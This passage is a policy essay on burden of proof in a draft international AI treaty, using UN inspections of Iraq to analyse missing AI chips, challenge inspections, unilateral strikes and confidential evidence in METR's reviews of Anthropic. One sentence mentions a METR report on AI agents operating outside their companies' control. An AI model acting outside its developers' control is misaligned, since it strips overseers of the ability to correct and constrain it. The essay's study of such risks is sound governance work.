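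The draft treaty requires supervised destruction, which solves the problem for chips that owners scrap after the agreement begins. Owners would get a certificate and could not resell the parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips to give owners a reason not to throw them away. A state without a certificate would then have broken a rule it could easily have followed, which is a much better reason to penalise it than missing paperwork from before the agreement.

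The 40,000 chips in the example are harder, because nobody can witness the destruction of chips that are already gone. Negotiators could agree on an allowance for old losses, based on normal failure rates and whatever invoices survive, and apply the strict rule only to later ones. The IAEA was similarly lenient when it accepted that South Africa had no figures for the uranium in its early experiments. But cheats could hide chips within the allowance. An allowance of two per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be 400,000, ten times the number missing in the example.

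Governments will also make honest mistakes. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Beijing could therefore sign its first register in good faith and later discover a hall full of chips it had not known about. If reporting them meant admitting a violation, Beijing would face the same dilemma as Iraq, whose admissions about past programmes made the Council less willing to lift sanctions.

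The draft treaty's 90-day register updates give states a regular chance to correct the record. But the treaty does not protect a state whose update reveals that an earlier register was wrong. Its rule on training is slightly more lenient, since a state that discovers a training run above the limit must stop and report it but faces no automatic penalty.

A safer rule would promise no penalty for any correction that a state volunteers in, say, the first year, as long as the chips come under monitoring. The promise should lapse once inspectors ask about those particular chips. Otherwise, a state could hide chips and admit to them only when inspectors were about to find them. It would still be hard to decide whether some corrections were voluntary. In August 1995, Iraq disclosed its biological warheads before inspectors had confronted it with Hussein Kamel's account, but only because it expected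 Kamel to talk.

### Closing a question

Iraq often complained that inspectors' questions never ended. The UN Security Council had tried to address this in *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA 60 days from the start of their work in Iraq to draw up a programme for the Council's approval. The programme had to include the "key remaining disarmament tasks", with "clearly defined and precise" requirements for each.

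The Council did not define which tasks were "key" or what counted as having "cooperated in all respects". In *UN Resolution 1284*, the Arms Control Association expected those definitions to dramatically affect Iraq's prospects of sanctions relief. UNMOVIC was still choosing the tasks on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, so Iraq went through nearly all the inspections without a final list.

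Even a precise list might not have been enough. UNMOVIC's request for two inventory diaries from 1991 was precise, but Iraq replied that it did not have them. A task also has to be something that an honest state can finish. Such a state may be unable to prove that it scrapped its chips, but it can hand over every purchase and recycling record it has, let inspectors interview the technicians in private, and open any 50 sites the inspectors choose, even if the records turn out to be useless.

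The agreement could then set a date for closing the question, such as two years after the state finishes its tasks, if inspectors have found no sign of the chips by then. Closing it would end any penalties over the gap without declaring that the state had told the truth. Inspectors could reopen it if a missing serial number turned up, but not just because they had new questions.

The two-year wait would substitute monitoring for proof about the past. Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's monitoring system to address unresolved disarmament issues as well as prevent new weapons work. UNMOVIC later thought that monitoring could partly make up for questions it might never settle. This approach suits hidden chips quite well, because they are dangerous only when somebody runs them. At 700 watts each, 40,000 chips running together would need about 28 megawatts, along with staff and spare parts. AI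 chips also typically last only a few years, so an old gap should matter less over time.

Better algorithms, however, would let the missing chips do more over time. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the 40,000 chips could train a model next year that would take 240,000 chips today. Monitoring would therefore have to continue until most of the missing chips had probably worn out, and it would be weakest if the state had divided them among many small sites. It would do very little about a hidden copy of a forbidden model, because a copy stored on a drive uses no electricity.

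A state also needs a reason to finish its tasks. Resolution 1284 offered Iraq a suspension of the sanctions on civilian trade after 120 days of full cooperation, but the Council only expressed its "intention" to grant it. Each suspension would last 120 days. If the head of either inspection body reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise. Iraq's supporters would have needed nine votes and no veto to start a suspension, renew it, or keep it in place after a bad report, so the United States could have blocked relief at every stage.

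A more believable offer would reverse these defaults. Relief would start when inspectors certified that the tasks were complete and continue unless the Council voted to end it. The main reward in the draft treaty is access to chips, since normally sales between members would go ahead and sales to other countries would not. That gives countries a reason to join, but members get nothing extra for clearing up a difficult question.

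### Disputes under the draft treaty

The draft treaty does not follow any one of the three rules. American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and owners must switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot verify. In both cases doubt counts against the owner, which seems fair because the owner loses only the use of some chips.

Accusations against a state follow a different procedure. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for similar requests. If the explanation is inadequate, the accuser can go to an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. The Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But Scher and colleagues set no standard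 of proof for finding a violation and do not say what should happen to a state that answers every question but cannot prove its answers.

The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The accuser needs "credible information" about dangerous AI work, and the whole Executive Council must agree. The state must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other members can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the missing chips were in 40 buildings out of 1,000 plausible ones, 20 random searches would have about a 56 per cent chance of finding any of them. Good intelligence would improve those odds.

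Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself, so an accuser would in effect have to persuade the state it was accusing. Other states would not have this protection. The agreement could instead let an inspection go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, and exclude the accused state from the vote.

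A member that cannot get the Council to agree could still act alone. The draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines for disputes, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting. But the Council reviews an attack only afterwards, so the attacker initially judges its own evidence. As with Resolution 1441, a government that thinks the formal process is blocked could decide for itself that a violation has occurred.

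"Credible evidence" is also a low standard for starting a war, especially if it is left undefined. UNMOVIC's "credible information" about Iraq's undeclared anthrax was largely correct about production, but it did not show that the anthrax still existed.

The draft also makes the accuser's case easier by presuming intent. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption is sensible because nobody can observe an aim directly, but it applies only to AI development. The 40,000 missing chips might break the rules on registering and destroying hardware even if nobody had trained anything. The draft therefore would not justify an attack over the missing chips alone. A frightened government might misread it, and negotiators could prevent that by adding one sentence to make this clear.

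The commentary on the draft cites the American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent. Scher and colleagues use such precedents to show that states can take these measures, not that they work. The 1998 strikes are also a warning, because they followed a dispute over inspections in a country that had probably destroyed its banned stockpiles seven years earlier.

### Evidence that only the inspectors can see

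A company or government may have good evidence and refuse to publish it. For example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to remove any of it from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

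METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. UNMOVIC asked for similar trust when it based its anthrax estimate on information it did not disclose.

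There is some reason to trust METR, because it was willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Private access did not settle everything, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

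Secrecy had been much less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside the companies' control. None of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The difference is probably due to the subject, since evidence about why a company's research is speeding up is useful to its competitors. An agreement that limited training and research would often need such evidence.

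If the accused has to prove its compliance, someone must decide how much its secret evidence counts. Ignoring all of it would punish companies for protecting trade secrets, but accepting it on their word would make the burden of proof meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to have inspectors whom both sides accept see all the evidence and publish their conclusions, with a list of what they relied on. Accusers with secret intelligence should have to show it to the same inspectors. The IAEA had to examine the documents about uranium from Niger before it could establish that they were not authentic.

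This works only if the inspectors keep companies' secrets. The draft treaty promises confidentiality, but it also requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A Japanese or French company would then open its files to the governments of its strongest competitors. This is a commercial version of the conflict between transparency and security that led Saddam to keep inspectors out of his palaces.

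### Cheats who play for time

The main objection to making accusers prove their case is that a cheating state can use the delay. When the Council debated Resolution 1284, the United States complained of Iraq's history of "cheat and retreat" with inspectors, according to the United Nations (1999). Delay could matter even more with AI. If a state took the full five days to explain itself and another day to open a site, 40,000 hidden chips could do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in those six days, eight times the draft treaty's limit.

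But the early steps could come before proof. On the day inspectors notice the gap, the agreement could stop new deliveries and require the state to switch off 40,000 of its declared chips. An honest state would temporarily lose about 2 per cent of its computing power, while a cheating state would gain no extra computing power from its hidden chips. It could still use those chips for forbidden work.

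Severe penalties also do less to stop a hidden project than the objection implies. Nobody can seize or bomb chips without knowing where they are, and a government that has found them already has the evidence the stepped rule requires. A government can impose sanctions without finding the chips, but they would probably take longer to work than the ten weeks needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

Whether to punish unexplained gaps anyway depends on how much harm a successful cheat could do. Suppose inspectors find 100 gaps like this one over the years, ten of which involve cheating, and extra inspections expose seven of the ten. That leaves 93 unexplained gaps, and punishing all of them would hit 90 honest states along with three cheats. If each wrongful punishment does 10 units of harm, the total is 900, so the punishments are worthwhile only if each remaining cheat would otherwise do more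 than 300 units of harm. That assumes punishment always stops the cheating. If it does so only half the time, the figure is 600.

Anyone who thinks a secret project could lead to human extinction will put the harm far above 600, and on those numbers the objection succeeds. But treating honest states harshly would also lead some governments to refuse to join and others to hide gaps they might have reported. Inspectors would then have more missing chips to find and less help finding them. The objection is strongest against a procedure that requires the accuser to have proof before anything is done, and much weaker against one that starts immediately with measures that are easy to reverse.

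### Britain's proposed compact

The British government has proposed something much less detailed. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In November he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

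Burnham calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

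The second and third aims resemble the early duties under a stepped burden of proof, because developers would have to disclose what they know and let others check it. But the announcement contains no limit on training, no count of chips and no penalties. It also leaves open what happens if the experts cannot reach a conclusion, and whether a developer that reports an old incident late would get any protection. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may fill some of these gaps.

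Governments may find it easier to reach an AI agreement if it doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441 without agreeing on who could decide that Iraq had committed a further breach or what would follow, and they were still arguing about both when the invasion began. An AI agreement with the same gaps would leave governments to settle the rules of proof during the first serious accusation, when each would already know which rule favoured its side.
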